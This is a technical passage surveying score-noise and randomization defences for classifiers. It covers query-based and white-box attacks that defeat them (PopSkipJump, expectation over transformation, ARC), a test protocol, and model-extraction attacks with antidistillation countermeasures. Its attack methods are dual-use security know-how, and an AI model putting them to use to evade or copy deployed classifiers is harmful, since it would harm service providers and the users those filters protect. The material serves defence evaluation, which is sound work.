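The noise hurt label-based attacks at least as much as score-based ones, because label-based attacks spend most of their queries near the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, pixel noise of 0.01 changed the label for about 25% of these attacks' queries but only 2% of ordinary images. Output noise added before the threshold also affects these queries more than ordinary images. The Bandit-TD attack did better with more noise, probably because noise alone causes some errors that count as successes.

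Byun and colleagues also tested HopSkipJump with a majority vote over repeated queries. They stress that repeats are wasteful when the total number of queries is fixed. With 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 18.2% of the time with five repeats per input, against 22.7% without repeats. But repeats helped in their tests with more queries. With 200,000 queries, the success rate was 46.6% with twenty repeats, against 31.0% without. When the classifier had no added noise, HopSkipJump reached 89% with only 5,000 queries.

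### An attack designed for noisy labels

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues adapted HopSkipJump to classifiers that return random labels. The original attack starts with a misclassified image and repeats three steps. First, it runs a binary search between this image and the target image to find a point on the decision boundary. Next, it samples random steps around that point and uses their labels to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Finally, it moves in that direction to get a better starting point for the next search. If randomness flips a single label during the binary search, the attack can end up far from the boundary.

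PopSkipJump, the adapted version, makes three changes:

1. It assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the search line, with an unknown position, steepness and background error rate. It chooses each query to reveal as much as possible about these three numbers, and updates its estimates after every answer.
2. It uses the estimates to calculate how many random steps it needs to match the accuracy of HopSkipJump's gradient estimate without noise. That number is

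   n = C²/(1 − C²) · (d − 1)/α²,

   where C is the desired cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions, d is the number of values in the input, and α measures how strongly the labels depend on the part of each step that points in the true direction.
3. It takes much larger random steps, over a thousand times larger on CIFAR-10, because the answers are then less noisy.

On MNIST, replacing 10% of the labels with random wrong ones made the changes HopSkipJump needed to reach the boundary six times as large, but increased PopSkipJump's by only 8%. PopSkipJump used a median of 17,931 queries, about 40% more than the 12,844 that HopSkipJump used without noise.

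It also matched HopSkipJump's noiseless results when the defense was input noise, random cropping or a network that randomly switches off some of its units. At high noise levels, however, the attack can take orders of magnitude more queries than without noise, up to a million per image.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did not test score noise added before a threshold, but their formula for n covers it. Suppose the attacker has found the boundary, and a random step changes the base score by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation s. Under uniform noise,

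α = (s/δ) · (2Φ(δ/s) − 1),

compared with √(2/π) without noise. The number of queries therefore grows by a factor of 2/(πα²). For an attacker who sees scores and queries pairs of opposite steps, a similar calculation gives a factor of 1 + δ²/(6s²). Both factors compare gradient estimates of equal quality and assume that the score is roughly linear over one step. For δ = 0.1 they come to:

| Typical change in score per step | Extra cost with scores | Extra cost with labels only |
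|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 times as many queries | 1.4 times |
| 0.01 | 18 times | 64 times |
| 0.001 | 1,700 times | 6,400 times |

### Larger steps

Judging by the table and the signal-to-noise bound, which grows with β², an attacker could counter the noise by taking larger steps. Aithal and Li reply that larger steps make the gradient estimate worse. A long step measures the average slope over a stretch of the input space, which may differ from the slope at x if the score curves.

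Park and colleagues' experiments with ZOO support this reply. On MNIST, larger steps helped the attack only slightly against noise with σ = 0.1 and sharply reduced its success on the undefended network.

The reply holds for some attacks but not in general. PopSkipJump increased HopSkipJump's sampling radius by several orders of magnitude and found no significant loss on noiseless classifiers. ZOO changes one pixel value at a time, so even a large step may barely move the score, while a random step that changes every pixel can move it much further. A designer who sets σ by testing against attacks with their default step sizes will probably overestimate the protection.

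### Substitute models

An attacker can also train or download a substitute model, find adversarial examples for it with white-box methods, and submit them to the real classifier. These examples often fool it too, because networks trained on similar data make similar mistakes. Noise on the real classifier's output cannot disrupt the search, which runs on the substitute. At most, it changes the result for examples near the real classifier's decision boundary. Khan and colleagues state that their defence does not address this attack.

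Hybrid attacks use the substitute's gradients to choose which directions to query. P-RGF still succeeded on 36% of images against Inception-v3 at σ = 0.01, and on 56% against another ImageNet network, ResNet-50. Byun and colleagues tested a different hybrid, the Subspace attack, whose success rate fell from 100% to 61% with pixel noise of 0.01. Against a network trained on adversarial examples, the same noise cut its success rate from 82% to 42%. Most of that 42% were images that the network misclassified even before the attack.

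### Defences and attacks since 2021

The success rates above come from papers published between 2019 and 2021, and attacks have improved since then. BruSLeAttack (2024), for example, changes only a few pixels and uses the results of earlier queries to choose which pixels to try next. The older percentages therefore don't reliably predict how often attacks would succeed against a service that adds score noise today.

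Recent defences often reshape the scores by a fixed rule instead of adding noise. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, argue that attackers can average out random noise or send more queries. They make the same objection to Dashtbani and colleagues' random scaling of logits. Their defence calculates a small change to the probabilities that keeps the top label but makes the visible gradient point away from the direction that would help the attacker.

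Fixed rules have a different weakness, since an attacker may work them out. An earlier defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (2022), makes the margin appear to rise over ranges where it is falling. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) overcame much of this protection with an attack that reverses direction whenever it stops making progress, reducing the classifier's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%.

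Fu and colleagues then propose a rule that divides the margin into intervals. Within each interval, the reported margin alternates between rising and falling as the true margin rises, which is meant to keep an attacker from knowing which direction to search. But the rising pieces always land in the upper part of the interval and the falling pieces in the lower part. An attacker who knows the interval length and the dividing point can therefore recover the true margin exactly, a weakness that fresh noise does not have.

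### Which attackers the noise slows

The results so far are for fresh noise. They also hold for keyed noise when the attacker samples many different neighbours, unless g is smooth.

| Attacker | Effect of fresh noise on the score |
|---|---|
| Sees scores and takes tiny steps | Often fails within a million queries; the cost can rise a thousandfold or more |
| Sees scores and takes steps that move the score by about δ | Almost none, about 20% more queries |
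| Sees only labels and uses an attack designed for exact answers | Often fails, though the boundary attack tolerated small noise |
| Sees only labels and allows for noise, as PopSkipJump does | From about 40% more queries to orders of magnitude more, depending on step size |
| Sees only labels, and the noise never changes a label | None |
| Combines queries with a substitute model | Lower success, but still 36% to 61% in most tests |
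| Uses only a substitute model | None, except for examples that land near the boundary |

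## Testing against attackers who know the model

Because a white-box attacker can compute the slopes of f' directly, output noise hides nothing from this attacker except the draw itself.

### The expected score and its gradient

With fresh noise, the program draws g without looking at the input. If g has mean zero, then

E[f'(x) + δ · g] = f'(x) and E[∇(f'(x) + δ · g)] = ∇f'(x).

The second equation holds even without the average, because δ · g is a constant once the program has drawn g, and adding a constant does not change the slope. The attacker can also delete the noise from a private copy of the program and attack f' directly.

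Keyed noise varies with the input, so under any one key the score changes abruptly between nearby inputs. But an attacker without the key has no reason to expect higher noise at one input than at another, so the expected score is again f'(x) and the best plan is to attack f'.

In the running example, suppose such an attack moves an email's base score from 0.30 to −0.15. With δ = 0.1, the noisy score lies between −0.25 and −0.05, so the email gets through on every draw and under every key. The noise only forces the attacker to lower the score by 0.40 instead of 0.30, a third more, to be certain of success.

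An attacker who has the key does better than against f' alone. At a base score of 0.05, one rewording in four gets a random term low enough to pass, so twelve rewordings give a 97% chance that at least one passes. The attacker can check them offline and send only one that passes. A drop of a little over 0.20 in the base score can therefore be enough to pass.

Khan and colleagues tested output noise against a standard white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner, which looks for the smallest change to the input that produces a wrong label. The noise gave some protection when the attack used single draws. Both targeted and untargeted attacks overcame it by averaging over 10 to 100 draws. The follow-up by Park and colleagues had the same result.

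The noise probably gave partial protection by changing the direction of the attack's steps, even though the gradient of the score is exact. The attack follows the gradient of a loss computed from the noisy scores. With a single score, noise changes only the length of that gradient, so an attack that uses only its direction takes the same steps as it would without noise. With several classes, noise can also change how much each class's gradient contributes to the gradient of the loss, which changes its direction.

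Averaging the loss is not quite the same as averaging the scores. For a class with probability p and noise of variance σ², Khan and colleagues use the approximation

E[log(p + noise)] ≈ log p − σ²/(2p²).

Averaging more logarithms does not shrink the last term. With σ = 0.01, this term makes the slope 4% too steep at p = 0.05 and about 25% too steep at p = 0.02. The attacker can avoid the error by averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm.

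### When a random choice can help

Adding noise to a single score fails against an attacker who knows the model, because lowering f' works against every draw of the noise. Randomization can help when different draws require the attacker to make different changes.

Suppose an email provider has two spam filters. Filter A scores emails by their wording and filter B by their links, and both give a certain spam email a score of 0.8. Changing the wording by an amount u₁ lowers A's score to 0.8 − u₁, and changing the links by u₂ lowers B's score to 0.8 − u₂. The spammer's total change, √(u₁² + u₂²), can be at most 1.

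A spammer who uses the whole limit on the wording lowers A's score to −0.2, and one who uses it all on the links lowers B's score to −0.2. Getting past both filters takes a change of more than 0.8 in each, for a combined size of at least 1.13, which is over the limit. If the provider always uses the same filter, the spammer always succeeds. If the provider picks the filter by tossing a fair coin after the email arrives, no edit succeeds more than half the time. With a biased coin, the spammer could target the filter used more often and succeed more than half the time, so a fair coin is best.

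Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, turn this example into a general condition. For a labelled input, they define the matching penny gap as the difference between two probabilities:

gap = P(some allowed change fools the drawn classifier) − max over changes of P(that change fools the drawn classifier).

In the first probability the change may depend on the draw, and in the second it may not. For the email above the gap is 1 − ½ = ½. They prove that

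adversarial risk of the mixture = average adversarial risk of its members − average gap.

A mixture's adversarial risk is therefore never higher than the average of its members' risks. The mixture beats its best member exactly when the average gap is larger than the difference between that average risk and the best member's risk. If A has an adversarial risk of 40% and B has 50%, the average is 45%, so an even mixture beats A only if the average gap is more than 5 percentage points. Each input like the email above contributes a gap of ½, so such inputs must make up more than 10% of the total.

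One of the paper's examples uses four data points in a plane. No straight-line boundary has an adversarial risk below 1/3 in this example, but an even mixture of two lines has a risk of 1/4.

With two classes and fresh noise, R(f') is a mixture of copies of f' with thresholds between −δ and δ. If any change can push f' below a threshold, the change that lowers f' the most does too, which makes the gap zero on every input. The adversarial risk of R(f') is therefore the average risk over these thresholds, and the best fixed threshold has a risk no higher than this average. Keyed noise gives the same risk against an attacker who lacks the key and submits one altered input without first querying the classifier.

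### Replacing a mixture with one classifier

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also prove that, for any probabilistic classifier with two classes, there is a deterministic classifier that does at least as well. Let h(x) be the probability that the probabilistic classifier labels x as 1. For each α between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier that returns 1 when h(x) > α.

1. Take an input whose true label is 0. The attacker's best change raises h to some maximum H, and the probabilistic classifier then errs with probability H.
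2. The deterministic classifier errs on the same altered input if α < H. If α is uniform on [0, 1], this also has probability H.
3. The same argument with the labels exchanged covers inputs whose true label is 1.
4. The risk of the probabilistic classifier is therefore the average risk of the deterministic ones, and at least one of them is no worse than the average. (For some discontinuous h the average is lower still, which only strengthens the conclusion.)

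For the even mixture of A and B, this procedure produces two filters. One marks an email as spam if either A or B does, and the other only if both do. On the email above, the "either" filter never fails and the "both" filter always does, so their average failure rate is ½, the same as the mixture's. The "either" filter also raises more false alarms. The theorem guarantees that one of the two filters is at least as good as the mixture over all mail, but it doesn't identify which.

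The better classifier may lie outside the class that the designer started with. If A and B each have a straight boundary, the region where at least one of them reports spam usually has a corner, which a straight line can't reproduce. In an extreme case from the paper, there is one data point, and the classifiers are all the straight lines at distance exactly ε from it. An attacker can defeat any one line by moving the point to where the line touches the circle of radius ε. If the line's direction is chosen at random, any particular move succeeds with probability zero. A classifier that gives the correct label throughout a larger disc does equally well, but its boundary is not a straight line.

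For a mixture of neural networks, the deterministic replacement is a weighted vote that runs every network on every query, whereas the mixture runs only one. For noise on the input, the replacement is a form of randomized smoothing with an adjustable threshold, which needs many noisy copies of each input. With two classes, randomization may therefore save computation, but it cannot make a classifier more robust than a deterministic one can be.

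The threshold theorem seems to contradict *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), which argues that a randomized classifier can outperform any deterministic one. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that the 2020 proof assumes an attacker who is penalized for making changes. The threshold theorem limits the size of each change but includes no such penalty.

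### Three or more classes

The theorem fails with three classes. In one counterexample, three points of different classes lie so that any two can reach a common spot within the limit ε, but no spot is within reach of all three. A deterministic classifier must give each shared spot one label, so it can protect only one of the three points, and its adversarial risk is at least 2/3. A randomized classifier can assign each shared spot the label of either point that can reach it, with equal probability. Every point then keeps its correct label at least half the time, and the risk falls to 1/2.

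Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, analyse a ring of five points in which only neighbours conflict. A deterministic classifier can protect two of the five, for a risk of 3/5, while a coin toss again gives 1/2. They prove that randomization can help only if the pattern of conflicts contains a ring of at least four points without shortcuts, the complement of such a ring, or a group like the three points above. In the best cases they construct, the advantage approaches 1/2.

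R(f') could carry out such a coin toss if f' gave the two competing classes equal scores throughout each shared region, because the noise would then break the tie. An ordinary trained network has ties only along thin boundaries, and an attacker can usually move an input past them, so adding noise to such a network probably helps little.

### Targeted and indiscriminate attacks

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, ask how a defender should randomize between two classifiers of unequal accuracy that disagree on a share Δ of inputs. In their model of a targeted attack, the attacker picks an input that evades one of the classifiers. The attack always works if the defender draws that classifier, and works with probability 1 − Δ if the defender draws the other.

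If the defender uses the attacked classifier with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ) = 1 − (1 − p)Δ.

The attacker targets the classifier that is used more often, so the defender should use each half the time, whatever their accuracies. The attack then succeeds at a rate of 1 − Δ/2, where Δ is the fraction of inputs on which the two classifiers disagree. Two classifiers that each err on 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10%, so the attack succeeds at least 95% of the time. More accurate classifiers can disagree on even fewer inputs, so mixing them helps less.

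Suppose the running filter switched between thresholds of −0.1 and 0.1, with 4% of mail scoring between them. Its Δ would be 0.04, and this formula would put the attacker's success rate at 98%, but a spammer who aims below the lower threshold would succeed 100% of the time.

In the model, an altered input is as likely as an ordinary one to make the classifiers disagree. This assumption is doubtful because a change designed for one network may fail against another, even when both are accurate on ordinary data. The example of the email with two filters is the extreme case of this.

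Vorobeychik and Li find that a defender facing indiscriminate attacks, which alter a broad range of inputs without targeting one classifier's weak points, should usually use the more accurate classifier rather than randomize. An exception is when randomizing would tempt the attacker to choose the classifier that is harder to attack. Vorobeychik and Li class much spam as indiscriminate and spear phishing, which is tailored to one victim, as targeted.

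In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated whether noise can help an algorithm. Yudkowsky held that wherever a random choice improves an algorithm, a well-informed deterministic choice should improve it at least as much. Aaronson replied with the example of a string of n bits that contains n/4 ones, all in the left half or all in the right half. A deterministic program may have to read n/4 + 1 bits to find out which half contains the ones, but a program that reads bits at random finds a one after about four reads. Yudkowsky answered that this worst case assumes an opponent who knows the program but not the random bits.

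A white-box attacker facing fresh noise is that kind of opponent, so Aaronson's point applies in principle, and the three-class example supports it. The two-class theorem supports Yudkowsky's position, although the deterministic classifier it provides may take more computation to run.

### Fixing the draws in advance

*Distributional Adversarial Loss*, which makes a classifier deterministic with a majority vote over fixed draws, also proves how many draws are enough. Suppose that on a given input a single draw errs with probability below ½ − η, whatever change the attacker makes. If A is the number of allowed changes and β the tolerated chance of a bad set of draws, then

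t = (100/η²) · log(A/β)

draws are enough. For a CIFAR-10 image whose 3,072 values may each move by up to 8 levels, A is 17³⁰⁷². With η = 0.1 the formula asks for 87 million draws. A standard probability bound reduces this to about 435,000, still far too many for a neural network.

In the paper's experiments, a much smaller vote, of 11 networks each trained with its own fixed random filters, worked about as well as a vote over 30 fresh random draws. On unaltered images, accuracy was 86.0% for the 11 networks and 85.8% for the 30 draws. Under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the gradient in small steps and stays within the limit, it was 63.0% and 62.5%. Under AutoAttack, a suite that includes stronger versions of PGD, accuracy was higher than under PGD, at 67.0% and 65.9%. A stronger attack should lower accuracy, so the attacks were probably not at full strength against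 either system.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) fixed the random seeds of three published defences. Two kept essentially the same robustness, though one had to combine about five noisy copies to do so. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it with an image-generating model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. Three patterns were enough to match fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning step.

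The 21-point drop with one pattern still needs explaining. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that an attack on a randomized defence is designed against one set of random draws but tested against another, so it has to carry over between what are in effect different classifiers. Changes designed under one fixed draw and tested under another gave robustness figures consistent with those in earlier papers. Fresh noise therefore hinders an attacker, but a leaked or reused seed removes this obstacle. For R(f'), the obstacle is at most δ.

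### Attacks that average over the noise

The usual way to attack a randomized classifier is expectation over transformation. At each step, the attacker runs the classifier with m random draws and follows the average gradient of the loss L:

(1/m) Σⱼ ∇L(R(x; kⱼ), y).

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested whether attacks need averaging. Earlier attacks had broken five randomized defences using 4,000 to 100,000 gradient computations. The researchers repeated these attacks with m = 1, adjusting the number and size of the steps, and still succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. Breaking a defence that randomly rescales images took 200 gradient computations instead of 30,000. An attack that takes many small steps already averages over the noise across those steps.

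Averaging did help the attacker against larger noise. With Gaussian input noise of σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, an attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps and one draw per step.

Gao and colleagues also found that noise protects a network mainly while the network is bad at classifying noisy inputs. They illustrate this with two equally common classes whose inputs are Gaussian with means −1 and 1 and variance 1. The defence adds Gaussian noise with mean 1 to the input. The figures below use their formulas with noise of variance 1 and an attacker who can move the input by 0.5.

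| Classifier | Correct before attack | Correct after attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, boundary unchanged | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, boundary moved to fit it | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, boundary moved, majority of many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The classifier gives fewer correct answers after the attack with noise than without it. The survival rate in the last column rises only because the noise has already made many of the fragile correct answers wrong. In tests on photographs, training the network on noisy or transformed images restored its accuracy but removed much of the protection.

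Later tests of BaRT, one of these defences, gave similar results. BaRT applies a random series of image transformations, and *DRIFT* (2025) reports that attacks adapted to BaRT reduced its accuracy to below 10% on two networks. In the query setting, Dashtbani and colleagues found that an averaging attack succeeded about 70% of the time against output noise.

### When averaging finds the wrong change

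Expectation over transformation can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag show that an attack on the average loss may target a classifier that is not in the mixture.

In the example of the two filters, an edit split evenly between wording and links lowers both scores to 0.8 − 0.71 = 0.09, so both filters still catch the email. An edit to the wording alone gets past A, so it succeeds half the time. Yet the usual loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a score s, averages 0.65 for the even split and only 0.58 for the wording edit. An attacker who maximizes the average loss therefore chooses the even split, even though it never gets past either filter.

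Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC to avoid this. It goes through the classifiers one at a time, changes the input to fool the current one, and keeps the change only if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. They used ARC to retest the training method from *Randomization matters*, which trains a second network on adversarial examples made for the first and then picks one of the two at random.

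| Dataset | Single network, PGD | Mixture, averaging attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The mixture's accuracy under attack appeared to be 11 to 15 points higher than a single network's, but it was actually about 5 points lower. Under ARC, the best policy on CIFAR-10 was to use the first network every time. Restarting the averaging attack from ten random points did not reveal the problem, because restarts only help the attack find a better maximum of the wrong quantity.

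Another experiment used three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the examples designed to fool another, which suggests a large matching penny gap. But the mixture's accuracy was only 14.9% under ARC, compared with 43.4% under the averaging attack. The attacks on single networks had missed changes that fooled several networks at once.

*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) proves that finding the best change against a mixture is NP-hard, even for linear classifiers with two classes, when the number of classifiers grows with the dimension of the input. *Lattice Climber Attack* (Heredia, Négrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) presents a newer attack on mixtures, so ARC's figures may still be too favourable to the defender.

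R(f') with two classes avoids this problem because lowering f' is the attacker's best change against every draw of the noise. A mild version of the problem remains with several classes. If one incorrect class ties with the correct class, independent noise produces a wrong label half the time, and if two tie with it, two thirds of the time. An attacker may therefore prefer to raise the scores of two incorrect classes together, which an attack on the smallest margin would miss.

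### A test protocol

1. Switch the noise off and attack f' with several step sizes and starting points. For each input, record the lowest base score that the attack reaches or, with several classes, the scores of all classes.
2. Switch the noise on and submit the same altered inputs without giving the attacker the key. Compare the success rate with the one that the recorded scores and the noise distribution predict.
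3. Run the attack again with the noise on, averaging the scores over 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 draws before computing the loss. Keep the number of steps fixed at first, then repeat the test with a fixed total of gradient computations. For mixtures, add an attack such as ARC.
4. Give the attacker the key, and let the attack try many variants of each input offline. With fresh noise, freeze the draws instead, which shows the damage from a stolen generator state. Lucas and colleagues recommend testing a deterministic version in any case, because a tester can then search the neighbourhood of an input by brute force.
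5. Allow 1, 10 and 100 attempts per input, with a new variant for each attempt if the noise is keyed.
6. Report accuracy under attack as a share of all inputs, including those the classifier got wrong beforehand. Give the success rate per draw, over many draws and on every draw.

Suppose a tester runs this on 1,000 spam emails that the running filter catches. With the noise off, the attack brings 600 of them below −0.1, another 100 to scores spread evenly between −0.1 and 0, and 80 to scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The remaining 220 stay above 0.1. The other results then follow:

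| Test | Emails that get through |
|---|---|
| Noise off | 700 |
| Noise on, one draw | 695 on average |
| Noise on, every draw | 600 |
| Noise on, at least one of ten draws | about 765 |
| Key known, many variants | up to 780 |

Out of 1,000 emails, adding noise blocks 5 more when the attacker tries once, but lets about 65 more through when the attacker tries ten times. If an attack on the noisy classifier got only 300 emails through, the tester would know that the attack had failed, because 600 can get through whatever value the random term takes.

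Other faults also leave recognizable patterns:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Success keeps rising with more draws or steps | The attack has not reached its limit, so the true accuracy is lower than the reported one |
| Success falls as averaging increases, with total computation fixed | The attack has too few steps left |
| Success falls as averaging increases, with steps fixed | The average loss may be the wrong target, as it is for some mixtures |
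| Success is low per draw but high over ten draws | The defence fails against anyone who can retry |
| Success is much higher with the key | The protection depends on keeping the key secret |
| A stronger attack succeeds less often than a weaker one | The stronger attack has the wrong settings for this defence |
| More correct answers survive the attack, but fewer answers are correct overall | The noise causes errors before the attacker does anything |

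*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tests a randomized defence with averaging, query attacks and adversarial examples made on another network, which is a thorough set of tests by current standards. The defence's accuracy under PGD kept falling as the number of steps rose to 100. The paper reasonably interprets this as a sign that the gradients are informative, but it also means that 100 steps were not enough to find the defence's true accuracy.

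## Protection against copying the classifier

An attacker who does not have the parameters of f' can still copy it by submitting many inputs, recording the answers and training a new model on the pairs. This attack is known as model extraction. The copy saves the cost of further queries, can compete with the original service, and lets the attacker search for adversarial examples offline. Ullah and Khojasteh recount that the AI company Anthropic disclosed a campaign against its Claude models that involved over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

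If the service returns a probability for every class, the attacker can use distillation, which trains a "student" model to reproduce the probabilities of a "teacher" model. Engineers also use it to compress large networks into small ones. Probabilities of 0.50 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.15 for fox contain more information than the label "cat", because they also show that the image looks more like a dog than a fox.

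### Training averages out the noise

A linear score with d inputs has d + 1 unknown numbers, so an attacker can solve for them using d + 1 exact scores on suitable inputs. With output noise, the attacker needs more scores and fits the weights by least squares. If the attacker sets each input value to 1 or −1 at random, the error in each weight after N queries has a standard deviation of about σ/√N. For uniform noise with δ = 0.1, this is about 0.0006 after 10,000 queries.

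Keyed noise doesn't change this, because the attacker's inputs all differ and each gets its own random term. The copy also doesn't inherit the noise, because a model trained to minimize squared error on noisy scores approaches their average, which is f'(x). The copy can therefore be more accurate than the service. For example, a good copy of f' always catches the spam email with a base score of 0.04, which R(f') catches only 70% of the time.

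### Flipping labels at a constant rate

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, study services that return only labels. They treat extraction as a form of active learning, in which the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled. For example, binary search needs about log₂(1/ε) labels to locate a threshold on a line to within ε, while random sampling needs about 1/ε.

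Suppose the service flips each label with a fixed probability ρ below one half. The attacker can repeat every query and take the majority answer. If the attack needs q queries without noise, then

r = 8/(1 − 2ρ)² · ln(q/β)

repeats of each query are enough, where β is the tolerated chance that any majority is wrong. For ρ = 0.4, q = 900 and β = 5%, this comes to about 1,960 repeats per query, or $176 in total at the $0.0001 per query that Amazon charged.

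Algorithms designed for noisy labels are much cheaper. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extracted an undefended linear classifier with 64 inputs, trained on handwritten digits, for $0.09 (900 queries). When the classifier flipped 40% of its labels, a different algorithm extracted it for $3.65 (36,546 queries). In both cases the copied weights were within 0.0001 of the true ones, after scaling both sets to length 1. The second algorithm needs the value of ρ in advance. Even so, the defence adds less than four dollars to the cost of an attack, and it leaves the service with little value because honest users get the wrong label 40% of the time.

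With more than two classes, the most frequent answer can be right even when most answers are wrong. If a ten-class service replaces 60% of its labels with wrong ones spread evenly over the other nine classes, the right class still appears 40% of the time and each wrong class less than 7%.

R(f') flips labels only inside the band around the threshold. At a distance s from the threshold, 1 − 2ρ equals s/δ, so the number of repeats needed grows as (δ/s)². With δ = 0.1, emails 0.01 from the threshold need 100 times as many repeats as emails at the edge of the band. The attacker can ignore the emails closest to the threshold because there are few of them. If 400 of every 10,000 emails are spread evenly over the band, 40 score within 0.01 of the threshold, so a copy that gets only those 40 wrong agrees with f' on 99.6% of mail.

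### Noise that depends on the input

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also describe a 2014 experiment by Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang, who compared three ways for a linear classifier to answer queries:

- **Fixed weights:** return sign(⟨w, x⟩), where ⟨w, x⟩ is the weighted sum of the inputs.
- **Output noise:** return sign(⟨w, x⟩ + η), with a new η between −1 and 1 for each query.
- **Random weights:** draw new weights w from a Gaussian distribution for each query.

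On 15 datasets, the attacker's copy typically had about ten times as much error with random weights as with the other two methods. The output-noise version is R(f') with δ = 1 and only the label returned, so the construction did poorly in this comparison. An attacker who may submit any input can also overcome η by multiplying every input value by 100, which makes ⟨w, x⟩ a hundred times as large while η stays between −1 and 1. With random weights, the noise in the score grows along with the score.

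Random weights did stop the active learning algorithms that Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried. These algorithms choose inputs very close to the boundary, where the service's labels were wrong about half the time. However, a simpler attack that chooses its inputs at random succeeded:

1. Draw m random inputs x₁, …, xₘ of length 1 and query their labels y₁, …, yₘ, each 1 or −1.
2. Compute the average v = (1/m) Σ yᵢxᵢ.
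3. Scale v to length 1 and use it as the copied weights.

The components of yᵢxᵢ perpendicular to the true weights are positive as often as negative, so they cancel. The components along the true weights are positive on average, because each label is more likely to be right than wrong. The same argument applies to R(f') when f' is linear, its threshold is 0 and the noise is symmetric.

With input-dependent noise, copying the classifier to within an error of 0.1 took at most 10,000 queries ($1), and copying it to within 0.001 took about 10 million ($1,000). The noise therefore makes an accurate copy much more expensive, but a rough copy is still cheap.

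### A computed term instead of a random one

Mean-zero noise does not protect against copying because training the student model averages it out. The student does learn errors that are consistent across similar inputs. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to compute such errors for language models, and Ullah and Khojasteh adapted it to classifiers.

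The provider doesn't know the design of the attacker's student, so it trains a small proxy network to stand in for the student. Let θ be the proxy's parameters, p(y | x; θ) the probability the proxy gives to class y on input x, and ℓ(θ) the proxy's average disagreement with the teacher on held-out data. The provider then estimates how much learning each class on input x would worsen the student's performance.

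1. A small training step of size a towards class y changes the parameters from θ to θ + a · ∇log p(y | x; θ).
2. This changes the loss by about a · ⟨g, ∇log p(y | x; θ)⟩, where g = ∇ℓ(θ). A positive value means that the step makes the student worse. Computing this directly would take a separate gradient for every class on every query.
3. The inner product is also the rate at which log p(y | x; θ) changes as θ moves in the direction g. Two slightly shifted copies of the proxy are therefore enough to estimate it:

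   Δ(y | x) = [ log p(y | x; θ + hg) − log p(y | x; θ − hg) ] / (2h),

   where h is a small number.
4. The service adds λ · Δ(y | x) to the teacher's log-probability for each class and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

The direction g does not depend on the query, so the provider computes it once and stores the two shifted proxies. One forward pass through a proxy gives the log-probabilities of all classes. Each query therefore requires two small forward passes in addition to the teacher's own, whether there are 10 classes or 200. Savani and colleagues compare θ + hg with θ, which also takes two passes but has an error proportional to h instead of h².

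Suppose h = 0.003 and the two proxies give "fox" log-probabilities of −3.985 and −4.015. Then Δ = 0.03/0.006 = 5. With λ = 0.5, the service adds 2.5 to the log-probability of "fox", which multiplies the ratio of its probability to that of a class with Δ = 0 by about 12.

This term can be computed efficiently, but it is not random and has no fixed bound δ. Ullah and Khojasteh limit it with the per-input bound described earlier, which reduces λ wherever the top label would otherwise change.

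### Accuracy of the teacher and the student

In their tests, the attacker had unlabelled images from the teacher's own training set, 50,000 for each CIFAR dataset and 100,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. The attacker queried each image once and trained a smaller network on the teacher's outputs. The table gives accuracies with λ = 3, the strongest setting they tested with the bound on all three datasets.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
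|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, no defence | 92.7% | 71.2% | 80.1% |
| Student, no defence | 81.4% | 47.3% | 47.8% |
| Teacher, defence without bound | 15.1% | 7.2% | 33.4% |
| Student, defence without bound | 12.9% | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| Teacher, defence with bound | 92.7% | 71.2% | 80.1% |
| Student, defence with bound | 51.8% | 30.0% | 34.5% |
| Student trained only on labels, defence with bound | 81.6% | 47.0% | not measured |

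With the bound, the defence lowers the student's accuracy by 13 to 30 percentage points without changing the teacher's labels. Doing the same damage to the student without the bound would lower the teacher's accuracy by 22 to 33 points.

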